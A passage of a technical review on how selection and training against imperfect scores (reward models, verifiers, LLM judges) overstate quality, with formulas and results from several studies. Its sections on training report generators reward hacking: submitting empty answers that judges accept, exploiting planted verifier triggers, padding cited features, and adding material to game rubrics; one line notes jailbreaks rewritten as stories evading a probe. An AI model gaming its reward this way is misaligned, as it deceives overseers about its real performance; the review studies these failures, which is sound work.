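expected quality = average quality + (score − average score) × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

The fraction is the slope of the best straight-line prediction of quality from score, which is the covariance of quality and score divided by the variance of the score. Because the error is independent of quality, the covariance equals the variance of quality, and the variance of the score is the variance of quality plus the variance of the error. If quality and error are normally distributed, the line gives the exact average quality at each score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove the formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*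 and extend it approximately to small, bounded errors.

If quality and error both have a standard deviation of 1, the fraction is one half, so a candidate that scores 4 above average has an expected quality only 2 above average. The table shows what happens to the highest scorer as the pool grows, with average quality set to zero.

| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | Quality of the best candidate in the pool |
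|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

The winner's shortfall grows from 1.09 to 3.44, but its true quality also rises. When a developer screens a million candidates instead of a thousand, the winner is better but falls further short of its predicted score.

Larger errors in a screen raise the winning score, so a high winning score is not evidence of a good screen. If the error has a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, the top scorer among a thousand candidates has an average score of 7.25 but an average true quality of only 1.45.

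Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment, which in this example means shrinking every score by the fraction in the formula. If all the errors have the same variance, this corrects the forecast but doesn't change the order of the candidates, so the same one wins. The order can change if some scores are less reliable than others. A candidate with a score of 4 and an error standard deviation of 2 has an expected quality of 0.8, while one with a score of 3 and an error standard deviation of 1 has an expected quality of 1.5.

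A screen usually makes larger errors on unfamiliar candidates, meaning those unlike its training data, so they can make up a much larger share of the shortlist than of the pool. Suppose 90% of a pool is familiar, with errors of standard deviation 1, and 10% is unfamiliar, with errors of standard deviation 2. If true quality has the same distribution in both groups, about 87% of the candidates that score above 5 will be unfamiliar.

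### Selection in systems that rewrite their own instructions

Some AI systems try to improve by proposing changes to their own instructions and keeping those that score better on a small set of test questions. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how much such scores overstate the improvement. In each round, a small Qwen language model wrote four new versions of its instructions, and the system adopted the best-scoring version if it beat the current one. Hu and Tang also measured accuracy on 600 questions not used for selection.

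In a preregistered study, the final score on the selection questions exceeded accuracy on the held-out questions by 13 to 20 points when there were 16 selection questions, and by 1 to 5 points when there were 256. Two established tools for optimising prompts also produced inflated scores. With 16 validation questions, GEPA's scores overstated the gain by up to 26 points and MIPROv2's by up to 7.

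Most of the proposed changes were harmful. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of new versions improved on the current one, depending on the setting. If a rewrite lowers accuracy by 5 points and the test has a standard error of 5 points, the rewrite will look like an improvement about 16% of the time, and in those cases it will appear to gain 2.6 points on average. A system that adopts such changes can keep recording gains while its actual accuracy falls.

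Hu and Tang used a version of the shrinkage formula to predict the overstatement for changes adopted in the first round. With 16 questions, the predicted average was 9.0 points and the observed average was 9.1. The predictions were much less accurate in individual settings. In one, the predicted overstatement was 7.0 points and the observed overstatement was 12.9, though each setting had only four to six such changes.

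A candidate with an inflated score may still be a good choice. Using more questions to select candidates led to larger real gains on TREC, a question-classification task, but not on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, even though scores became less inflated on both. Much of the error in this study came from chance in a small test, which more questions can reduce. But a learned screen may give a candidate the same wrong score every time, so scoring it again would not help.

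### When the rise in quality stops

If the errors are normal and independent of quality, true quality must keep rising with the score, because the fraction in the formula is always positive. Gao and colleagues point out that this assumption can't explain their experiments, in which true quality eventually fell. The errors in those experiments were either not normal or not independent of quality.

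A rare scoring glitch can make the winner's true quality fall as the batch grows. Suppose that one candidate in a thousand in the table's pool gets 20 extra points, regardless of its quality. A batch of 100 usually contains no such candidate, and the winner's true quality averages about 1.6. A batch of 1,000 has a 63% chance of containing at least one, and when it does, a glitched candidate always wins. The winner's average true quality falls to about 1.0, compared with 2.29 without the glitch. A developer who checked the screen on 500 labelled examples would have a 61% chance of never seeing the glitch.

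If the glitch has a fixed size, quality starts to rise again once the pool contains many glitched candidates, because selection among them depends partly on merit. Quality never recovers if larger pools keep producing much larger errors. Whether they do depends on the tail of the error distribution, or how quickly extreme errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Other distributions, such as the normal distribution, are light-tailed.

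*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a result for each of the two extremes. Both results concern candidates that score above a threshold, and both assume that error is independent of quality. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

If the error is heavy-tailed and the tail of true quality is sufficiently lighter, expected quality returns to the pool average as the threshold rises. A sum of two such variables is usually extreme because one of them is extreme, and here that is almost always the error. The candidate's quality is then no better than that of a random draw. (The proof needs a condition slightly stronger than a heavy tail, called subexponentiality.)

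If the probability of an error falls faster than any exponential as the error grows, and quality has no upper limit, expected quality rises without bound with the score. A candidate needs some quality as well as luck to reach a very high score, because luck alone is too improbable.

An error with an exactly exponential tail falls between the two theorems. Suppose quality is normal, the error follows a Laplace distribution, which has exponential tails, and both have a standard deviation of 1. Each extra point of quality then multiplies the chance of passing any high threshold by e^1.41. As the threshold rises, the expected quality of the candidates that pass therefore levels off at 1.41 above average. Three screens whose errors all have a standard deviation of 1 can thus lead to quality that rises forever, levels off or falls back to average, and the usual summary of accuracy on a validation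 set would not distinguish them.

### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

Developers who train a generator to earn high scores from a reward model often penalise it for moving too far from its original behaviour, as measured by KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty may not help if the scores are heavy-tailed, because some generators will then have an arbitrarily high average score with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

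Suppose one output in a billion scores above 1,000, and those outputs average 1,500 while the rest average about zero. If the generator were changed to produce those outputs 0.5% of the time, its average score would rise by 7.5 points. Its divergence from the original generator would be only about 0.07 nats, less than the 0.19 nats from picking the better of two outputs. If true quality is light-tailed, such a small divergence can hardly improve it, so nearly all of the gain in score is error.

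This result doesn't require error and quality to be independent. However, it shows only that such generators exist, and Kwa and colleagues don't claim that training would usually find them. They also prove that if errors are light-tailed, true quality grows without bound as the developer relaxes the penalty, but that proof needs independence.

Independence is a strong assumption, and weaker versions of it may not be enough to ensure that quality keeps rising with the score. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The screen makes no error on candidates with a quality below −1 or above 1, and an error with a standard deviation of 2 on the mediocre candidates in between. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. But a score of 10 almost always comes from a mediocre candidate with a large positive error, because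 a true quality of 10 is far rarer than an error of that size. Kwa and colleagues say that expected quality tends to 0 as the score rises. It actually tends to 1, because candidates near the top of the mediocre range need a slightly smaller error to reach the same score, but their point holds because expected quality still stops improving.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether the errors of real reward models are heavy-tailed, using two open models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, Starling, with 7 billion. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were roughly normal. Its scores for 30,000 random strings of tokens were harder to classify. The researchers also searched for strings that Starling would score extremely high, but the ones they found scored only moderately higher than ordinary text and were so improbable that a generator would gain almost nothing by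 producing them.

These results are limited evidence of light tails. A sample of 16,000 is too small to show much about errors that occur once in a million outputs, and the researchers measured the distribution of scores because they could not observe the errors separately. They suspect that true quality fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments because of errors that depend on quality. If so, showing that a reward model has light tails would not make it safe to select much harder on its scores.

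### The cap on accept/reject screening

False accepts limit what selection can achieve, even when the verifier only accepts or rejects candidates and so gives no extreme scores. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* gives an exact formula for the chance that the final answer is correct.

Let p be the chance that a candidate is correct, τ the chance that the verifier accepts a correct one, and f the false accept rate. A random candidate is both correct and accepted with probability a = τp. The verifier accepts a random candidate, correct or not, with probability s = τp + f(1 − p). The developer draws N candidates and submits an accepted one at random, or nothing if the verifier rejects them all.

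Picking at random among the accepted candidates is the same as shuffling all N and taking the first that passes. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − s)^N. Since the candidates are independent, the first to pass is correct with probability a/s, wherever in the order it comes. The probability of success is therefore

S_N = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N).

As N grows, the second factor approaches 1 and success approaches a/s, the fraction of accepted candidates that are correct. Suppose 10% of candidates are correct, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct ones and 5% of wrong ones. Then a is 0.09, s is 0.135 and the limit is two thirds.

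| Candidates | Coverage (at least one is correct) | Success (the submitted one is correct) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% |
| 10 | 65% | 51% |
| 20 | 88% | 63% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 66.6% |
| No limit | 100% | 66.7% |

Generating more than 20 candidates adds little. Halving the false accept rate to 2.5% would raise the limit to 80%. Accepting every correct answer instead of 90% of them would raise it only to 69%, because a developer can make up for false rejects by drawing more candidates.

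*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* derives the same limit in a different way. In its analysis, the improvement over submitting a random candidate is proportional to Youden's index, τ − f, which is the rate at which the verifier accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. If the two rates are equal, the index is zero and the verifier gives no improvement, however many candidates it screens.

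Stroebl and colleagues compared the accuracy models could reach on programming problems through unlimited resampling with GPT-4o's accuracy in a single attempt. Some weaker models could never match GPT-4o, because even their programs that passed the unit tests were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts. Better tests could close such a gap, but more computation can't.

### Why later attempts are riskier

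The formula assumes that every candidate has the same chance of being correct. This may be reasonable within one problem, but problems differ in difficulty, and the candidates that pass after many attempts come mostly from the hard ones.

The same verifier might screen answers to a set of problems, half easy and half hard, where the generator is right 50% of the time on easy problems and 1% of the time on hard ones. With one attempt per problem, about 14% of the accepted answers are wrong, since most accepted answers are to easy problems. With unlimited attempts, the verifier eventually accepts an answer to every problem, and 45% of the accepted answers are wrong, including 85% of those to hard problems.

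Stroebl and colleagues found this pattern on HumanEval, where problems tended to be either very easy or very hard for a given model. Models solved the easy ones within a few attempts, and further attempts mostly produced programs that passed by mistake. The best number of attempts was therefore often five or fewer, even when computation was treated as free. The share of faulty programs rose steeply with more attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama models, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference.

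The best number also depends on what happens when nothing passes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* examines an AI agent that fixes bugs in real software and a language model that verifies its fixes. With a single attempt, the agent fixed 32.5% of the bugs without the verifier but 25.1% when the verifier had to approve its work, because the verifier rejected some correct fixes and no second attempt could replace them. These figures don't count the benefit of stopping bad fixes. With several attempts, strict screening became worthwhile.

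### Selecting the top score

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* proves that when a developer submits the highest-scoring candidate, the chance of success approaches the precision at the very top of the score range as the number of candidates grows. Precision at lower scores stops mattering because a large enough batch will almost always contain a candidate with a top score.

We can calculate the chance that the top-scoring candidate in a finite batch is correct by dividing the scores into bands. If R_b is the chance that a candidate scores in band b or lower, the highest score among N candidates falls in band b with probability R_b^N − R_(b−1)^N. Multiplying this probability by the share of candidates in band b that are correct, then adding the results for all bands, gives the chance that the top-scoring candidate is correct.

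Suppose that of every 1,000 candidates, 900 get a low score (28 correct), 95 get a high score (70 correct), and 5 get a top score (2 correct). Overall, 10% are correct. The highest-scoring candidate has a 47% chance of being correct when there are ten candidates and 66% when there are fifty, because it usually comes from the high band. With a thousand candidates and the same screen and generator, the chance falls to 40%, because the highest-scoring candidate almost always comes from the top band. A test on a few hundred labelled candidates would include only one or two from the top band.

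Candidates at the top of the score range can also be better than the rest. In the bug-fixing example, submitting the highest-scoring fix worked better than using any fixed threshold once there were two or more attempts. But the outcome is hard to forecast. When the researchers replaced the measured tails of the score distribution with those of a normal distribution, their forecast went from about 5 points too high to about 7 points too low.

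Majority voting is a form of top-score selection in which an answer's score is the number of times the generator gives it. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to 128 competition problems from the MATH dataset, with 10,000 samples per problem. At least one sample was correct for 98% of the problems, but the accuracy of majority voting stayed near 43%.

Voting averages out random errors, but it can't correct an error the generator makes consistently. If the generator gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, a large enough vote will choose the wrong one. The model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. A few correct answers among thousands of samples are enough for coverage but not to win a vote.

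### Robots that choose among possible actions

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested selection on a simulated robot arm. A fixed model proposed between 1 and 75 short sequences of movements, and a verifier predicted the result of each in a physics simulator. The verifier scored each predicted result, giving equal weight to safety and progress on the task, and the robot carried out the sequence with the highest score. The researchers introduced one of three errors into the verifier: random errors in the predicted positions of objects, a predicted arm response to commands that was too weak, or one that was too strong.

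Averaged over all 60 test cases and the three types of verifier error, going from 1 candidate to 75 raised the share of tasks that the robot completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% with a perfect verifier. The share of attempts with a safety violation fell from 10.3% to 9.1% with the faulty verifiers and to 4.5% with the perfect one. More candidates did no harm on average, but the verifiers' errors removed about four fifths of the possible reduction in safety violations.

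The researchers also report cases they chose because adding candidates made results worse. One group of tasks took place near simulated human hands or people, with an arm that responded too strongly in the verifier's simulation. As the number of candidates rose from 30 to 75, safe completion fell from 82% to 70% and violations rose from 10% to 18%. In a soda handover task, safe completion fell from 50% with 5 candidates to 10% with 75. The first group had 50 attempts per setting, and the soda task had only 10. Choosing the largest declines from so many small samples is also likely to exaggerate them, for the same reason that the highest-scoring candidates disappoint.

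A further test gives better evidence of how selection picks out the verifier's mistakes. The researchers took saved situations with 75 candidates each, discarded every candidate the verifier predicted to be unsafe, and chose the one with the most progress from the rest. This stricter rule chose an action that was actually unsafe in 95 situations when given the first 5 candidates, and in 161 when given all 75. Part of the increase may come from situations where none of the first 5 looked safe, since the researchers left those out of the count. But all the unsafe actions the rule chose had passed the safety check, so no stricter use of the same predictions could have stopped them.

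## How does true quality change as optimisation against the screen increases?

As a developer optimises harder against a screen, true quality usually rises quickly, then levels off. In many experiments it eventually falls while the screen's score keeps rising, which researchers call overoptimisation. This can happen when a developer picks the highest-scoring output from a growing pool of candidates, or trains the generator to produce outputs that score well.

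### Measuring the pressure

Researchers measure optimisation pressure by the KL divergence between the generator's output distributions before and after optimisation. This measure applies to both best-of-N selection and training, whereas the number of candidates, a natural measure for best-of-N, has no equivalent in training.

For best-of-N selection, the divergence depends only on N, provided that no two outputs have the same score. Let u be the share of the generator's possible outputs that score lower than a given output. For a random output, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of N, the probability density at u is N × u^(N−1), because the other N − 1 candidates must all score lower. The divergence is the average logarithm of this density among winners. Since log u averages −1/N among winners,

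KL = log N + (N − 1) × (−1/N) = log N − (N − 1)/N.

Selecting the best of 10 candidates moves the output distribution 1.4 nats from the original. The distance rises to 5.9 nats for the best of 1,000 and 10.0 nats for the best of 60,000.

The same divergence can reflect different amounts of optimisation. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the generator to make high-scoring outputs more likely, needed far more divergence than best-of-N selection for the same change in quality. Training can add to the divergence by altering outputs in ways that don't affect the score. Conversely, a tiny divergence can raise the score a great deal if the screen's errors are heavy-tailed.

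### Where the curve peaks

Measuring overoptimisation takes more labels than most researchers can afford to collect from people. Gao and colleagues (2022) therefore used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold standard" in place of human judges. This model compared 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised the responses of a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy and recorded how the gold model's score changed.

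Two formulas fitted the results. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score was

best-of-N: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d).

The constants α and β differ between proxies and between the two methods. Roughly, α is how fast quality improves at the start, and β is how fast the improvement wears off. Both formulas came from trial and error, but the one for best-of-N, chosen using data up to N = 1,000, then predicted the results up to N = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right near the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

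The best-of-N curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. At that point d is α/2β, the divergence is α²/4β², and the gain is α²/4β. (A caption in the paper mislabels α/2β, the position of the peak, as the maximum score.) If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when the divergence is 6.25 nats, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 candidates. The gain returns to zero at four times that divergence, which would take about 200 billion candidates, so with these constants a developer using best-of-N would in practice lose only part of the gain.

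Larger proxies had a smaller β, so quality fell more slowly. Generators with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence, though the larger one gained less from optimisation because it started out better. Penalising divergence during training had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

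Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to distribution shift, because optimisation produces responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after longer answers stop being better.

Results for individual prompts are much less regular than the averages. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers according to a small proxy was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55, higher than that of the correct answer. The gold model can therefore be wrong too, and the curves measure how far a proxy departs from a larger model, which may differ from how far it departs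 from human judgement.

### How preference data limits the gain

Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, and that more data helped beyond that point. They could not find a clean formula for the effect of data size, but *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives one from a simplified model.

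In the model, the quality of each possible response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random share p of the responses suitable. The developer has M comparisons between pairs of responses and may move the generator by at most K nats on average from a starting point that ignores quality. The average gain in true quality then satisfies

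gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof has two short halves. One shows that the divergence budget limits the gain to σ√(2K). It uses a standard inequality: the average of any quantity f after optimisation is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of e^f before optimisation. Let f be t × (quality − μ), where t is any positive number. Before optimisation, quality is normal, so the average of e^f is at most e^(t²σ²/2). The inequality then gives t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2, and dividing by t gives

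gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

This holds for every t, and the right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The other half shows that the data impose a similar limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which at most 2pM, on average, suit the prompt. The data contain no information about other responses, so choosing one yields only average quality. The gain therefore can't exceed the average lead of the best suitable response in the data, even if the developer knew the exact quality of each.

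Call this lead Z, and count it as zero if no suitable response is above average. Then e^(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of e^(t × (quality − μ)) over the suitable responses, so its average is at most (1 + 2pM) × e^(t²σ²/2). The average of tZ can't exceed the logarithm of the average of e^(tZ), by Jensen's inequality. Dividing by t gives

average Z ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2.

This is the earlier expression with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so the best choice of t gives σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). Both limits apply, so the formula takes the smaller one.

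Suppose that p is 0.001 and the developer has 300,000 comparisons. Then log(1 + 2pM) is 6.4, and the gain can't exceed 3.6σ. Optimising beyond 6.4 nats, which is equivalent to taking the best of about 1,600 candidates, doesn't raise the limit. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend a divergence budget that grows in line with log(pM). They also show that a developer with a large dataset can come within a factor of about √2 of the limit by taking about √(2M) responses and comparing every pair. Random mistakes in the comparisons lower the gain but don't change the form of the law.

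The bound is an upper limit and doesn't predict the fall in true quality that Gao and colleagues observed. In the construction that comes close to the bound, a response's proxy score is its expected quality given the data, so a larger divergence budget never lowers true quality on average. True quality can fall only if the proxy overrates some responses relative to the evidence, as an ordinary trained reward model may do.

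### How well the law fits

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They generated 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model judged 300 pairs per prompt, for a total of 300,000 comparisons. They then trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They evaluated each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-N selection reached at any N.

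For the smallest proxy, a linear function of √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The pattern also held for the larger proxies, for another optimisation method, which reweights the sampled responses, and when random errors had changed a third of the labels.

More data therefore brings slowly diminishing returns. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the data by 500 but √(log M) by only about 1.4. (The fitted lines have an intercept, so the gain itself need not grow by the same factor.)

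The square root is less certain than the logarithm. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well as √(log M) (99.0% against 99.2%), and slightly better with noisy labels. For the larger proxies with clean labels, √(log M) fitted better by a statistically significant margin. Over the tested range, log M roughly doubles while √(log M) grows 1.4 times, so the two formulas' forecasts would increasingly diverge for much larger datasets.

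The experiment also differs from the theory, in which a response that never appeared in the comparisons can't contribute to the gain. Every response in the evaluation was new to the proxy, so the theory, read literally, would predict no gain. The proxies must have generalised from similar responses, which the theory represents only crudely through p. Nobody has measured p, so a developer can't yet calculate the right divergence budget from the formula. The researchers also added comparisons only by adding prompts, did not train a generator against the proxies, and again used a model's score as the measure of true quality.

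### How much a safe proxy must contain

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a related result about an AI agent that acts in the world well enough to find whatever outcome its proxy scores highest. For outcomes to stay above a safety threshold, the proxy must contain at least a certain amount of information about the designer's true preferences.

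In the simplest version, each outcome is either safe or unsafe, and the agent can reach it with probability a. The proxy must contain at least D/a bits, where D is the KL divergence, in bits, between the required chance of a safe result and the chance that a random outcome is safe. If 1 outcome in 1,000 is safe and the designer wants a safe result 90% of the time, D is 8.5 bits. If the agent can reach any given outcome with a probability of one in a million, the proxy needs at least 8.5 million bits. A comparison between two outcomes supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 8.5 million comparisons. The proxy needs this much information because the designer doesn't know which outcomes the agent will be able to reach, so the proxy has to pick out a safe one from any set that turns out to be reachable.

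The theorem assumes that knowing whether one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. This is a strong assumption, since a learned screen is useful only if similar candidates tend to be of similar quality. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to independent groups of outcomes, where all outcomes within a group are equally good. The requirement then depends on how easily the agent can reach a group, and it can be much smaller if the groups are large. They argue that it would still be huge for a coding agent, but they assume that the agent can reach either every outcome in a group or none.

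They also prove that a little optimisation can help even when the proxy contains very little information. Under a mild condition, whatever limit is set on the number of bits in the proxy, some proxy within that limit gives better results than acting without information when optimised at some strength. The proof doesn't show how large the improvement is or how a developer would find the right strength.

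### Random errors in training

Developers also train generators against verifiers that only accept or reject answers. A common method samples several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

If the verifier's errors are random, they weaken the signal without reversing it. With a false accept rate of f and a false reject rate of r, a wrong answer earns f on average and a correct one earns 1 − r. Training responds to the difference, which is 1 − f − r. Errors of 10% and 20% therefore leave 70% of the signal. This factor is Youden's index again. At zero, the generator learns nothing about correctness, and below zero it learns to give wrong answers. (Some training methods also divide rewards by their standard deviation, which changes the factor.)

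Generators can tolerate a lot of random error. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, leaving a factor of 0.2. A Qwen model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. But a Llama model in the same study collapsed when the researchers reversed 30% of the rewards, although a factor of 0.4 should only have slowed learning. In another study they cite, false accepts did more damage than false rejects at the same factor.

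Random errors can also lower the final accuracy if the developer penalises divergence, because the penalty stays the same while the signal shrinks. Suppose a generator starts at 20% correct and the penalty is 0.5 per nat. With a perfect verifier, the best trade-off between reward and penalty is at 65% correct. If errors halve the signal, the best trade-off falls to 40%, and longer training would not close the gap.

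### Errors that a generator can learn

An exploitable error can do far more damage at the same rate. Suppose that 1% of a generator's outputs contain no answer but have a feature that makes the screen always accept them, and that training reinforces these outputs and correct answers equally. If training continues until every output passes, about 95% of outputs will be correct on a problem that the generator initially solves 20% of the time, but about 91% will contain no answer on a problem that it initially solves 0.1% of the time. A real model also carries habits from one problem to the next, which should favour the empty outputs because the same feature gets them accepted on every problem, while a correct answer works on only one.

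Gupta and Joshi report on controlled experiments in which Egashira and colleagues planted errors in a verifier for arithmetic problems, so that certain triggers in the generator's output raised its reward. With one trigger, the generator's final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under the error-free verifier. With another, accuracy stalled at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time did no such harm because it gave the generator too little advantage. The damage depended on how much the trigger raised the reward and how often the generator initially produced it.

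LLM judges contain errors like this without anyone planting them. In one study in the survey, training against a judge collapsed in 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems. The generators in those runs eventually submitted mostly empty answers, which the judge accepted, and this behaviour became fixed within about 170 training steps. In another study, 94% of a generator's outputs became the same short opening phrase with no answer after it.

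A false accept that follows a fixed pattern isn't always exploitable. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which incomplete unit tests consistently passed certain wrong programs. These false accepts inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but hardly changed accuracy on separate problems, and the wrongly rewarded programs did not become more common over 800 steps.

### Training with a known true score

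Most of these studies have to estimate true quality, but Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, chose a task where they could calculate it exactly. A language model had to explain why an automatic access rule allowed or blocked a request by citing which of ten features of the request determined the decision. There were only 124,416 possible requests, so they could compute which features mattered in each case. The true score rewards an explanation for citing those features and no others.

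They trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against different verifiers, starting from a true score of 0.73. Before training, they also measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations, counting ties as half.

| Verifier used in training | Preferred the worse explanation | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0% | 0.84 and 0.91 (two runs) |
| Treats some related features as the same | 3% | 0.81 and 0.84 (two runs) |
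| Checks that no important feature is missing | 13% | 0.69 |
| Checks that the cited features settle the decision | 21% | 0.67 |
| Checks only the decision itself | 50% | 0.71 |

The two verifiers with the lowest final scores don't penalise irrelevant features. If three features matter and an explanation cites eight, including those three, both verifiers approve it, but only three eighths of the citations are correct. The model learned to add features until it was citing seven or eight of the ten. The proxy scores reached 0.94 and 0.97 while the true score fell below its starting level.

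The verifier that checked only the decision instead did harm by keeping the model from improving. Almost every explanation stated the decision correctly, so in 137 of the 150 steps all the explanations earned the same reward and the model had nothing to learn from. Its score stayed near where it started. This verifier preferred the worse explanation half the time, but it did less damage than one that did so a fifth of the time and rewarded a habit the model could learn.

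Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the comparison ten times with other models and settings. Training against the verifier that checks whether the features settle the decision gave a lower true score than exact training every time, and the difference exceeded two standard errors in seven of the ten repetitions. They could not explain why the size of the difference varied. The models were small, and explaining access rules is a narrow task.

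### Weak and strong graders

Medical advice and scientific explanations have no answer key, so developers often write a rubric of weighted criteria for each prompt. An LLM judge decides which criteria a response meets, and the weighted share becomes the reward. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, compared a weak judge with a strong one. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model separately against GPT-4o-mini (the weak judge) and GPT-OSS-120B (the strong one), and used a panel of three more capable models as a reference.

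Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of the medical criteria and 19.8% of the science criteria, judged against the panel's majority. GPT-OSS-120B wrongly credited 4.8% and 5.5%. These are shares of all criteria. The false accept rates must be higher, because they count only criteria that a response fails to meet.

With the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply, while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. Among the criteria that the weak judge had newly credited since the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier, the share that all three panel members rejected grew from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, this share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow.

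These shares overstate how much the model was exploiting the judge. A judge whose verdicts vary randomly will also give some new credits wrongly, and those errors make up a larger share of the total when real improvement slows. HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by doctors, provides better evidence. The HealthBench score of the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the score of the model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

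Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, though the weak judge made about seven times as many. They gave full credit for meeting part of a criterion, credited claims that the response only implied, or accepted content that was on topic but did not meet the criterion.

A better judge can't make up for what a rubric leaves out. After medical training with the strong judge, the panel members preferred the trained model's response on 85.8% of prompts when they followed the rubric, but preferred the original model's response on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.1 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.9 and conciseness by 2.9. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded a response for including something and only 9% for avoiding something, so adding material was the easiest way to raise the score. Mahmoud and colleagues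 did not test whether changing this balance would solve the problem. They trained each version only once, and their reference panel consisted of language models, which may share some of the judges' mistakes.

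## What happens when the producer of the candidates adapts to the screen?

An adaptive adversary can search for the weak spots that are found only by chance in training, and needs just one. A low average error rate doesn't limit the damage, because an adversary who finds a kind of bad request that the screen always misses can choose to send only that kind. Testers can easily overlook such a weak spot. If it covers 1 in 10,000 of the bad requests in a test, it adds only 0.01 percentage points to the average miss rate.

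Separate error rates for each kind of attack are more informative than a single combined rate. For instance, the Gemini probe that missed 2% of known jailbreaks missed 42% of attacks rewritten as stories. But even the worst of these rates covers only the kinds of attack that the testers thought of.

### A published threshold

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt et al., 2015) models this problem as a game. A "Jury" publishes a classifier, and a "Contestant" then changes their own features if being accepted is worth more to them than the money or effort the change takes. The Jury wants its verdict to match the correct label for the Contestant's original features.

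For example, a research funder might score proposals from 0 to 10, with scores spread evenly over that range. A proposal deserves funding if its first draft scores at least 6. Authors can raise their scores by up to two points with cosmetic edits, and they will do so if that gets them funded. If the funder publishes a threshold of 6, every author whose draft scored between 4 and 6 edits it and passes, so a third of the passing proposals don't deserve funding. If the threshold is 8, only drafts that scored at least 6 can reach it, so every verdict is correct. However, half of the authors whose proposals deserve funding now have to make pointless edits to pass.

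This works only if the funder knows how many points authors will add and if bad authors won't add more than good ones. If bad authors will add three points and good authors only two, the threshold has to be 9 to stop every bad proposal, and it then rejects a quarter of the good ones. Safety screens probably face this problem, because an attacker may keep trying long after an ordinary user has given up.

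With many features, even a funder who knows all the costs may be unable to calculate the best classifier. Hardt and colleagues prove that finding a nearly optimal one is NP-hard for general cost functions, even for someone who knows every correct label. No efficient method can therefore solve every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves a similar result for a more modest goal, finding a classifier that no small change would improve. Both results concern the hardest cases, so an operator may still find a good classifier in practice.

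### Retraining on data that the screen has changed

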